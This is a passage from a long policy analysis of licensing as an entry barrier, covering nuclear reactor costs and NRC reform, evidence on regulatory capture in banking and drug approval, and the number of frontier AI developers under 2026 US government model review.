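| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $2,132 | 2.7 |

The final costs in the lower rows include changes that the NRC ordered after 1979. The estimates do not, because utilities estimated costs before construction started. Those estimates had doubled by 1974–75, so utilities expected plants to cost much more four years before the accident. By then, the earliest plants had already cost twice as much as expected.

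The most cited international study is Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, which covers 349 reactors in seven countries. It found that American reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors completed before it. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, uses this result to argue that the NRC's power to order changes during construction raised costs more than any other regulatory tool in the years after the accident.

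The comparison probably overstates the effect of those orders, because costs were already rising quickly. Lovering and colleagues found that costs rose about 23 percent a year among 48 reactors that utilities started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident. At that rate, costs multiply by 2.8 in five years. The reactors that were unfinished at the time of the accident had generally been started later than the others, so much of the gap might have appeared even without the orders. But stricter rules may have partly caused the earlier rise too, and nobody knows how long it would have continued.

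*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) divides the cost of a standard Westinghouse design into 61 accounts. It finds that 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. Safety rules may have contributed to these indirect costs. A 1988 federal cost report attributed the rise partly to a proliferation of regulations, and partly to designs that kept changing, rework and low morale.

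To separate these causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues examined one component, the airtight containment building around the reactor. They attributed roughly 30 percent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspections interrupting work on the site. Most of the rest came from design changes and from falling productivity for other reasons. In one survey, construction workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, and missing tools and materials accounted for 27 percent of that lost time, or about a fifth of the working day.

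The 30 percent figure depends on judgement, because slow work can have several causes and there is no record of how many hours were lost to each. It is also a narrow measure of regulation. For example, the newer containment design has a steel shell five times as thick as the old one, so that natural air flow can cool the reactor in an emergency. Eash-Gates and colleagues count this change as research and development, though safety was one reason for it. The direct cost of the containment building was also only 3 to 4 percent of the whole plant's cost in 1976 and 1987.

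In the EIA figures, the final cost rose from $623 to $2,346 per kilowatt. If safety rules caused 30 percent of that rise, plants would have cost about $1,830 per kilowatt without them, almost three times the original cost. If the rules caused 60 percent, the cost without them would still have more than doubled, to about $1,310.

Some of the rise in reactor costs came from the utilities' own choices. They ordered larger reactors, expecting them to be cheaper per kilowatt. According to the EIA's statistical model, a reactor 25 percent larger would have cost 12 percent less per kilowatt if it had taken the same time to build. But it took 18 percent longer, which added 22 percent to the cost, for a net increase of about 7 percent per kilowatt. Inexperience probably contributed too. Of the 61 utilities that owned nuclear plants, 31 had only one reactor, so they could not apply what they had learned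 to another.

Building the same design again did not usually lower costs either. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the four standard designs that American utilities used most, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

South Korea had safety licensing too, but its construction costs fell steadily, so licensing does not always make reactors more expensive over time. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary by the institute where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, points out that South Korea began with proven foreign designs and that a single utility designs, builds and runs its reactors. In *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler object that overnight costs leave out interest and delay. That omission matters especially for licensing, because a slow decision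 can make a plant much more expensive without changing its overnight cost.

### Vendors in other countries

Most countries with different regulators had fewer reactor vendors than the United States, which suggests that American licensing was not the main reason there were so few. The table draws on Stephen Thomas's *Corporate Policies of the Nuclear Vendors* (2019).

| Country | Main vendors | Position by 2018 |
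|---|---|---|
| Germany | Siemens, AEG | AEG collapsed in the 1970s, and Siemens left the industry after 2009 |
| Japan | Hitachi, Mitsubishi, Toshiba | Few prospects for exports |
| France | Framatome | Owned mainly by the state utility EDF after its parent's financial collapse |
| South Korea | Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power | One export order, for four reactors |
| Russia | Rosatom | State-owned, with a large export order book |
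| China | CNNC, CGN, SPI | All state-owned |

These countries also license reactors, so the table cannot show how many vendors an unlicensed industry would have. Governments also often chose a national champion. China's three vendors, for example, came from state reorganisation rather than open entry. But the similar numbers suggest that high development costs and limited orders leave room for only a few vendors in each country. The United States had four vendors during its boom, more than any country in the table.

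State ownership has also changed which vendors can survive. Hibbs notes that Russian and Chinese vendors can offer buyers financing that international export credit rules prevent Western companies from matching. To gain influence abroad, a government may accept losses that a private vendor would eventually have to recover. Even so, Rosatom had started construction on only one project by 2017, although it claimed about 30 export orders.

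American vendors disappeared mainly by being sold. The British government's fuel company bought Westinghouse's nuclear division in 1999, and then Combustion Engineering's nuclear business. Toshiba bought most of the combined company in 2006. General Electric left its reactor business largely to its partner Hitachi. These changes came more than 20 years after orders had stopped, because the companies could survive until then by selling fuel and services.

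### Approved designs without buyers

The NRC approved General Electric's advanced boiling water reactor and a Combustion Engineering design in 1997, and a newer General Electric design in 2015, but no American utility has built any of them. In 2016 Toshiba withdrew its application to renew approval for its version of the advanced boiling water reactor because it had no likely customers. These vendors had already paid for design approval, so that cost was no longer keeping them out of the market. But their buyers would still have needed a licence for each plant, and safety rules still affected what the plant cost.

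Interest in new reactors revived in the 2000s. At the peak, the NRC was reviewing combined licence applications for 28 new units. Then a recession reduced demand, and shale drilling made natural gas cheap. By 2015 a gas plant could produce electricity at about half the cost of a nuclear plant. Applicants suspended or withdrew many of their plans, although licensing had not become stricter in a way that would explain such a sudden change.

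Only two projects began construction, each with two Westinghouse reactors. The owners of the VC Summer plant in South Carolina abandoned theirs in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Georgia Power finished the other, at the Vogtle plant, in 2023–24. According to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *Financing the Nuclear Future*, Vogtle's two new units were the most expensive American reactors to date. Their estimated cost rose from an original $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers at Vogtle and Summer placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. The combined licence had removed the risk of waiting for a separate operating licence, but the projects still lacked experienced builders.

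Getting a reactor design approved can be slow and expensive for a new company. NuScale, founded in Oregon in 2007, designed a small modular reactor that could be made in a factory, and applied for design certification at the end of 2016. The NRC finished its technical review in 2020 and certified the design in January 2023, six years after the application. NuScale says that preparing the application cost more than $500 million and took over two million hours of work.

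Some of that money paid for engineering that a careful company would have done anyway. The rest was the cost of the licence, and a company without rich backers could not have paid it. The wait was also expensive, because a six-year delay reduces the value of future earnings by 44 percent at the 10 percent return assumed earlier.

NuScale's first project still failed. A group of public utilities based in Utah planned to build a 462-megawatt plant in Idaho, but its estimated cost reached $9.3 billion, and the expected price of its electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even after federal subsidies. Too few towns agreed to buy the power, and the utilities and NuScale cancelled the project in November 2023, ten months after the certification. The plant would have used a more powerful module than the certified one, so it needed further approval, which the NRC gave in 2025. That added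 some uncertainty, but the price was the more immediate problem. The application cost $500 million, about 5 percent of the estimated cost of this one plant, and NuScale could have spread that expense over later plants.

### Start-ups and easier licensing since 2024

Other new reactor designers had appeared before the government made licensing easier. X-energy dates from 2009, Oklo from 2013 and Kairos Power from 2016. Antares Nuclear started in 2023 (Patel, 2026, *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality*). So the old rules did not stop people from founding reactor companies. Some founders may have expected reform, since Congress had told the NRC in 2019 to write new rules for advanced reactors. Federal grants and investors' interest in low-carbon power also gave them reasons to start.

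The easing came in several steps:

- The ADVANCE Act of 2024 limited some of the fees that the NRC charges applicants. Pielke notes that the agency must still recover most of its costs through fees.
- In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to rewrite its rules and decide on new reactors within 18 months.
- A companion order told the Department of Energy to authorise test reactors itself, outside the NRC's licensing system.
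- A new set of NRC licensing rules, known as Part 53, lets applicants justify a design by its overall risk instead of following rules written for light-water reactors.

Part 53 was in place by October 2026, when the NRC amended it so that commercial applicants could use results from government test reactors. The agency described this as the first major change to its reactor rules finalised under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Later that month, the NRC finished a rule intended to settle most contested licensing hearings in about a year. In November it issued another that limits its safety advisory committee to novel or important safety issues, as reported in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

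The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed larger changes in 2026. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page plan from that summer, and Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* covers a further overhaul of licensing and oversight proposed in September. Most of the reform is therefore too recent to have affected the number of reactor vendors.

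The Department of Energy's route produced results sooner. The department chose 11 projects in August 2025, aiming to start at least three test reactors by 4 July 2026. World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) reports that Antares, Valar Atomics, Deployable Energy and Aalo Atomics met the deadline and that Oklo followed by early August. Antares's reactor was the first new design to start up at Idaho National Laboratory in more than 50 years.

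"Start up" here means reaching criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. Antares did so at essentially zero power, the Department of Energy (2026) describes Aalo's test the same way, and neither test generated electricity. A low-power test reactor is much easier to build and to make safe than a commercial plant. Still, five companies went from selection to a working reactor in about a year, so authorisation had probably been one of the obstacles to testing.

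Besides waiving the NRC's licence requirement, however, the government gave the projects a deadline and political support, and supplied Antares with scarce enriched uranium. The department's procedure also resembles the NRC's, with safety analyses before construction and operation. The projects' speed may therefore owe as much to official priority as to lighter rules. Funding followed too, with Antares closing a $96 million round in December 2025 that accounts for most of the $140 million or more it has raised.

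Building a test reactor does not make any of the five designers an established vendor. A plant generally still needs an NRC licence to sell electricity to the public, and its designer must find customers who will accept the price. The number of start-ups that receive commercial orders after 2026 will be better evidence than the number that exist now. If orders come, easier licensing could be the reason, but so could cheaper construction, new subsidies or rising demand for electricity. If orders do not come even with licensing decisions within 18 months, construction costs will be the more likely obstacle.

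## The evidence on regulatory capture

Many of the rules that kept new firms out also suited existing firms. If incumbents obtained those rules, a safety licence could end up protecting its holders from competition. To test this, researchers need to know who wanted and who opposed each rule, as well as how many firms it removed.

### Stigler's claim

George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. This idea is now known as regulatory capture, although Stigler's article never used the phrase (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*). Stigler also hypothesized that every industry or occupation with enough political power will try to control entry.

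An industry has reason to ask for limits on entry rather than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it. If a government pays $10 million a year to an industry of ten firms, each gets $1 million. If the money draws in ten more firms, each gets $500,000.

Voters may allow a rule that benefits firms at their expense because each voter loses very little. Suppose the rule costs ten million customers $5 a year each and gives 50 firms $800,000 a year each. The customers lose $50 million in total and the firms gain only $40 million, but no customer would spend much time fighting over $5, and every firm could afford a lobbyist. Political parties need votes and money, and the firms can help with both.

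Stigler noted that the federal airline regulator had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. He also noted that the number of federally licensed trucking companies in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, although they carried far more freight. These figures suggest that regulators restricted entry, but they don't show that incumbents caused the restrictions.

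Stigler's study of truck weight limits in the early 1930s was closer to a real test. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so they threatened railways most in states where the average rail journey was short. Those states tended to set stricter weight limits. States where farmers owned many trucks tended to set looser ones, as did states with better roads. Stigler also tested when states began to license 11 occupations, but the evidence was weaker. More than half of the estimates were statistically insignificant, and he called the results "not robust". Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, judged the economic version of capture theory the most promising explanation of regulation, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence.

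Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) added that politicians also lose support when prices rise, so they balance producers against voters. The free-entry example shows how this could affect the number of licences. The firms' combined profit is highest, at about 2,656, with one firm. A second firm would reduce that profit by 406 and the price by 17.5. If each dollar off the price wins a politician as much support as $45 of industry profit, the lower price is worth 788, so the politician licenses the second firm. A third would reduce profit by a further 483, but its effect on the price would be worth only 394, so the politician stops at two. If each dollar off the price were worth $100 of profit, the politician would stop at five, compared with nine firms under open entry.

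Peltzman's version of capture theory is compatible with almost any number of firms, depending on how much voters matter, so counting firms cannot test it. A better test is whether restrictions are stricter, or last longer, where the groups that gain from them are more powerful.

### Small banks and the fight over branches

Banking allows this test because states had different laws and changed them at different times. *The Political Economy of Banking Regulation, 1864-1933* (White 1982) attributes the survival of branching restrictions largely to unit banks, which had only one office.

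In 1895 President Grover Cleveland recommended allowing national banks to open branches, partly because many farming areas had too few banks. Unit bankers, who ran single-office banks, opposed this because they feared competition from large city banks. Charles Dawes, who became Comptroller of the Currency in 1898, sided with them. He helped defeat a branching bill and instead promoted a lower capital requirement for small-town banks, which Congress adopted in 1900.

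A campaign against competition therefore helped produce the thousands of small national banks that opened over the next decade. Unit bankers kept out the branches of large banks but got many more small rivals, which then strengthened the lobby against branching.

In 1909, 26 states had no law against bank branches. As branches began to appear, unit bankers obtained prohibitions in all but seven of these states. Bankers' associations in Kansas, Iowa, Illinois and several other states sent their legislatures bills to ban branching, which the legislatures accepted. In California, where branch banking was already strong, a similar campaign failed. Bankers who wanted branches were fewer, and they disagreed about whether to seek nationwide branching or something more limited.

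White acknowledges that direct evidence of bankers' influence on legislatures is hard to find. A legislature that passed a bankers' association's bill might have passed something similar anyway. But the lobby succeeded in many states and survived the Depression, which makes its influence hard to dismiss.

The bank failures of the early 1930s weakened the unit bankers, and the first drafts of federal reform would have allowed branching across a state or trading area. Unit bankers wanted deposit insurance instead. City banks had long blocked it because they expected to pay for small banks' mistakes, but the panics turned the public in its favour. Congress created deposit insurance in 1933, which made wider branching seem less urgent. The same law let banks in the Federal Reserve System open branches only where state law allowed them.

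### Why borrowers supported unit banks

Unit banks also had popular support. Illinois voters rejected branching by two to one in a 1924 referendum. White describes how unit bankers played on public fears of monopoly, but *The Political Economy of Bank Entry Restrictions* (Calomiris and Ramírez, 2004) argues that some borrowers had good reasons of their own to oppose branches.

A bank with branches can move its lending to wherever borrowers have the best collateral. If land prices fall in one county, the bank may lend less there and more elsewhere. A unit bank has to keep lending locally, so it gives local landowners a kind of insurance. The table ranks the outcomes for a borrower in the model of Calomiris and Ramírez from 6 (best) to 1 (worst).

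| Land values | With branching | With unit banks |
|---|---|---|
| High here and elsewhere | 4 | 5 |
| Low here and elsewhere | 3 | 2 |
| High here, low elsewhere | 6 | 5 |
| Low here, high elsewhere | 1 | 2 |

When land values are high everywhere, borrowers do better with unit banks, because a bank that can lend only locally has fewer options when it sets its terms. When land values are low everywhere, borrowers do better with branching, because it increases the supply of credit. Landowners should therefore prefer unit banks in rich farming states and branches in poor ones. The model could also explain why 15 states relaxed their branching laws during the hard years from 1920 to 1939, but only four did so over the next four decades. The timing would also fit a simpler explanation, that bank failures weakened the unit bankers' lobby.

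Calomiris and Ramírez compared state banking laws in the 1920s. States with more farm wealth per farm resident or more homeowners with mortgages were more likely to restrict branching, and states with more manufacturing capital were less likely to. Manufacturers often needed larger loans than a bank with a single office could make, and their equipment was movable, unlike farmland. But the comparison covers at most 48 states, and the estimate for farm wealth becomes less certain when the model includes all three groups.

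By 1934, 25 states had suspended farm foreclosures. States that restricted branching were also less likely to do this. Calomiris and Ramírez take this as a sign that unit banks had protected farmers from a loss of credit. But a bank lobby strong enough to block branching might also have been strong enough to block a suspension of foreclosures.

It is also unclear how much of unit banks' income came from a lack of competition. Branching restrictions raised banks' profitability by a third to a half. They raised loan rates by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points but lowered deposit rates by only about 0.3 points. Calomiris and Ramírez argue that a monopoly would have exploited borrowers and depositors about equally, so most of the extra profit must have been payment for the greater risk of lending in one place.

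This argument assumes that borrowers and depositors were about equally sensitive to interest rates. A farmer might have been able to deposit savings at a distant bank but not borrow from it, because it did not know the farm. In that case, a local monopoly would also have raised loan rates much more than it lowered deposit rates. The figures fit either explanation, or a mixture of the two.

### Which states repealed their laws first

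If small banks kept the branching laws in place, states where small banks were strong should have repealed those laws later. Kroszner and Strahan tested this in a 1999 study using a hazard model, which estimates how likely a state that still has a restriction is to repeal it in a given year, and how that likelihood varies with the state's characteristics. Measured from 1970, the average time until repeal was 16 years. The table shows how that time changed when a characteristic was one standard deviation higher.

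| Characteristic of the state | Time until repeal |
|---|---|
| Small banks' share of banking | 4.7 years longer |
| Relative size of the insurance industry, where banks could sell insurance | 3.5 years longer |
| Democrats' share of state government | About 2 years longer |
| Share of small firms, which depend on bank loans | About 3 years shorter |

The insurance result is especially hard to explain by the public interest. Insurers had a reason to oppose large branching banks only where those banks could compete with them, and repeal came later in those places. The result for small firms fits either theory, because cheaper loans helped both those firms and the wider economy.

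The groups that had delayed repeal lost from it. Small banks lost market share afterwards, and insurers shrank relative to banks in states where banks could sell insurance.

The same interests showed in how Congress voted. In November 1991 the House of Representatives voted 210 to 208 for an amendment to allow interstate branching, though the bill it belonged to later failed. Members from states with a larger share of small banks were less likely to support the amendment. That share was 4 percent and 2 percent in the two sponsors' home states, against an average of 8 percent.

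Branching restrictions had helped to create the small banks, so a large share of small banks may partly reflect how strict a state's old law was. If strict states took longer to change their laws for reasons other than lobbying, as they may have, the result for small banks would exaggerate the effect of lobbying. But that would not easily explain the result for insurers.

Technology helps explain why the small banks eventually lost. Cash machines and money market funds made the limits on branching less valuable to them, so they had less reason to pay for lobbying. Courts ruled that networks of cash machines were not branches, so the machines could spread even where branching was illegal. Meanwhile, computerised credit scoring made it easier for large banks to lend to people they did not know, so they had more to gain from repeal.

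Kroszner and Strahan point out that this timing is odd if legislators were acting for the public. Customers would have gained most from repeal in the 1950s, when they depended heavily on the local bank, but states acted after the restrictions had become less harmful. Across the states, bank failure rates did not predict when a state would act. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the bank failures of the 1980s showed the public how fragile small local banks were. West Virginia does fit that explanation, since it relaxed its law in 1984 to help its weak economy.

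The best evidence of capture therefore concerns a law that helped to keep the number of American banks high. It protected many small banks by keeping large ones out. Stigler had noticed that small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refineries received a quota equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8 percent.

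### How large drug companies can gain without capture

In the drug industry, the advantage went to large firms, as Thomas's study of approval rules suggested. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, uses a mathematical model to show that large companies could have an advantage even if every company had the same political influence and the same quality of products. The model works as follows:

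1. A company submits a drug. The regulator knows how well it works but not how dangerous it is.
2. The regulator learns about the danger from trials. Each extra month of evidence is useful, but less so than the month before.
3. Approving a dangerous drug would damage the regulator's reputation, and the decision is hard to reverse. Delay also has a cost, because patients and the company press for approval.
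4. The regulator approves the drug once the benefit of doing so exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of waiting for more evidence.

The harm that the regulator has observed by time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here μ is the drug's true danger, and σz(t) is random variation that makes the danger harder to judge. If V₀ is the regulator's uncertainty about μ at the start, measured as a variance, then its uncertainty V at time t is given by

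1/V = 1/V₀ + t/σ²

Suppose that σ² is 1, with time measured in years, and that the regulator approves an apparently safe drug once V falls to 0.5. Approval then takes 1.75 years for a drug from an unknown company, if V₀ is 4, and one year for a drug from a company the regulator knows well, if V₀ is 1. This simplifies Carpenter's model, in which the decision also depends on how dangerous the drug appears.

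Carpenter finds that a company with many past applications can expect faster approval, even in some cases where its safety record is below average. The regulator is more certain about a familiar company's drugs, so it has less to learn by waiting.

Pressure from patients also favours large companies. When a disease has no treatment, organised patients may press hard for the first drug, so the regulator approves it sooner. Later drugs face less pressure and take longer to approve, even if they are better. Large companies often have the money to submit a drug first, and they can survive a delay that might ruin a company with only one product.

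The evidence fits these predictions. Carpenter cites Mary Olson's study of drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, which found that companies with more employees, research spending and past applications won approval faster, after allowing for clinical differences between the drugs. A 1995 General Accounting Office report also found that companies that had submitted more applications got faster reviews.

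However, the same pattern would appear if large companies had more influence over the FDA. Larger companies tend to have both more employees and more past applications, so a researcher has to find cases where experience and influence differ. Carpenter's model predicts that if two companies have equal political influence, the one with more past applications will get faster approval. Capture predicts faster approval for the more influential company when the regulator knows both equally well. A small company with the first drug for a serious disease is another useful case, because patient pressure should help it even if it has no lobbyists.

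The advantage of arriving first may not apply to every product. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* found that arriving first was a disadvantage for new types of medical device, perhaps because uncertainty about what evidence is enough outweighed any pressure from patients.

Learning and capture can also happen together. Carpenter notes that political influence may add to the advantages large companies would have had anyway. Evidence for his model therefore doesn't rule out capture, but it makes large companies' faster approvals much weaker proof of it.

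### The Atomic Energy Commission's double role

The AEC had a legal duty to promote nuclear power as well as to regulate it. Critics argued that it could not judge reactor safety impartially while promoting the technology. Congress ended this arrangement with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which gave licensing to the NRC and research to a separate agency.

The AEC subsidised would-be vendors, backed the Detroit fast breeder reactor despite its safety advisers' doubts, and issued permits for reactors made by rivals of the two market leaders. If established vendors had captured the AEC in the way Stigler described, it should have protected them from new competitors.

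General Electric and Westinghouse asked for and got a major benefit, the 1957 limit on accident liability. But the limit helped anyone who wanted to build or sell reactors, including their rivals. Under Stigler's theory, we would expect an established industry to prefer a benefit it did not have to share, but in 1957 the nuclear industry was hardly established.

The AEC's decision to concentrate on light-water reactors favoured General Electric and Westinghouse, but the AEC may have made it because other designs performed poorly. To show capture, a historian would need evidence that the vendors pressed for the decision and that the AEC would have kept supporting other designs without that pressure.

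The AEC's closeness to the industry probably encouraged more entry than it prevented, because subsidies and quick permits made reactors cheaper to build. No new American vendor entered the market under the more independent NRC after 1974, but there were hardly any orders by then, so this doesn't show whether the regulator's independence discouraged entry.

### Why a gain does not prove capture

In a later version of his essay, Stigler wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". By this reasoning, if a rule benefits large firms, that is evidence that they obtained it. Carpenter rejects this inference, and a calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how weak it can be.

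Suppose that half of all rules are the result of capture. Large firms gain an advantage over small ones from 90 percent of those rules. They also gain one from 70 percent of other rules, because they can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. If a rule helps large firms, the probability that they captured it is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56 percent

Learning that large firms gained from a rule raises the probability that it was captured only from 50 to 56 percent. If 60 percent of captured rules but only 15 percent of others lasted longest where the firms they protected were strongest, finding that pattern would by itself raise the probability from 50 to 80 percent. The timing of states' branching reforms is therefore better evidence of capture than the profits of unit banks.

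Even Peltzman later took a milder view than Stigler. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports his observation that rules which do good overall can still reduce competition. For example, drug testing costs large companies less relative to their size than it costs small ones, whether or not the large companies wanted the requirement.

An incumbent's support for a rule is also weak evidence of capture on its own. Parke-Davis welcomed strict vaccine regulation, but the deaths in St. Louis had already given Congress a strong reason to act. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) discusses a similar problem with an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the federal railway regulator, because it could be made "of great use to the railroads". This was only a prediction by someone who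 worked for large companies, though writers have often treated the letter as proof that the railways had captured the regulator.

Incumbents may also defend a rule they once opposed. Large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a limit on cotton dust in factories after they had paid to meet it. The economist Kip Viscusi attributed this to the barrier the limit created for newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive because the public supports it or because American political institutions make any change difficult.

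Capture can also take the form of lax enforcement. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, critics accused the offshore drilling regulator of approving whatever BP wanted. Carpenter and Moss consider capture plausible in such cases, but warn that close relations between officials and companies do not prove it. If a captured regulator lowers its standards for everyone, entry becomes cheaper and the number of firms may rise. If it lowers them only for incumbents, newcomers are at a greater disadvantage. Lobbying spending, including that of AI companies, does not show which of these an industry is seeking, so researchers have to look at which rules it supports and opposes.

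## Rules for frontier AI and the number of developers so far

The rules closest to an entry licence for AI date from 2023 in China and 2026 in the United States, so most of today's leading developers started without one.

### The leading developers

Three American companies are clearly ahead in late 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, through its Google DeepMind laboratory. The Center for American Progress lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among the other American developers of frontier models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the Chinese ones.

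The table shows estimates of how much computing power each of the largest developers uses, measured in Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip. The estimates come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI.

| Developer | Estimate for December 2025 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
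| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Computing power alone does not put a company at the frontier. Meta had nearly as much as Anthropic but has weaker models. The totals also include the computing power used to answer customers' requests, which was about half of OpenAI's total in 2025.

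The cost of staying in this group has risen quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips, so a newcomer needs investors or customers who will pay the rent, but not its own data centres.

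### How far behind the open-weight models are

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) names Meta and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu as makers of these open-weight models. More companies make open-weight models than closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, counts four substantive providers of closed models.

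On 1 September 2026, the four best models on a widely used index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched an open model's score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives estimates from several dates.

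| Estimate | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber capability | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, best open model (Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American open model (Amazon's Ergo) | December 2026 | 177 days |

Raschka's figures depend on the day he measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag has grown by a day each day since, and it will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model. The lags at release show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in mid-2026.

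The real gap is probably wider than three months. Raschka points out that the leading companies may have stronger models they have not released. Open models also lag further behind on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 8–10 months on these private tests and 4–6 months on public ones, possibly because developers tune their models to the public tests.

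Even an eight-month gap is short compared with the time it takes to bring a drug or reactor to market. Following the leaders also seems to cost much less than leading. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Counting only the companies at the very front therefore leaves out several that could reach the same level within a year.

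### Counting developers by training compute

Another way to count developers is by how much computation they have used to train a single model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP, in a list that runs to about mid-2025. They come from 12 developers:

- seven American: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection
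- three Chinese: ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei
- the French company Mistral
- the Saudi oil company Aramco

Three developers had announced a model of this size by the end of 2023, 11 by the end of 2024 and 12 by mid-2025. The number grew even though the cost of the largest training runs was rising sharply, because the threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP and that amount of computation gets cheaper every year as chips improve. Many of these companies crossed the threshold after the leaders had moved well past it. The only models on the list at 10^26 FLOP are xAI's Grok-3 and, on a speculative estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

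The count also includes companies that no longer compete at the frontier. Inflection's founders left for Microsoft in 2024 and took most of the staff with them, so the company stopped competing without closing or merging. Banking statistics would not record that as an exit either.

A compute threshold can also miss strong developers. DeepSeek is not among the 12 developers, although its R1 model was only about four months behind the best closed models. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the true number of developers may be somewhat higher.

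The number of models above a fixed compute threshold will probably grow fast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of about 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 45 and 148 models above that threshold by the end of 2028. But it forecast that only 14 to 16 models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date.

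These projections are for models, and one company can make many. Epoch's 12 developers made an average of 2.75 models each. At that ratio, 30 models would come from about 11 developers. A law with a fixed threshold could therefore cover a fast-growing number of models and companies even if the number of frontier developers stayed the same.

### Federal review of new models

American developers first agreed to government testing voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic have let a unit of the Commerce Department test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading companies agreed to this in May 2026, according to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026). By then the White House wanted more, because Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

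President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence.

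Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both, and they returned on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

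The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but has not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as de facto licensing and notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article that makes the same argument, so the two are not independent. But a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, which has different politics, reached the same conclusion in June. *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the officials in charge.

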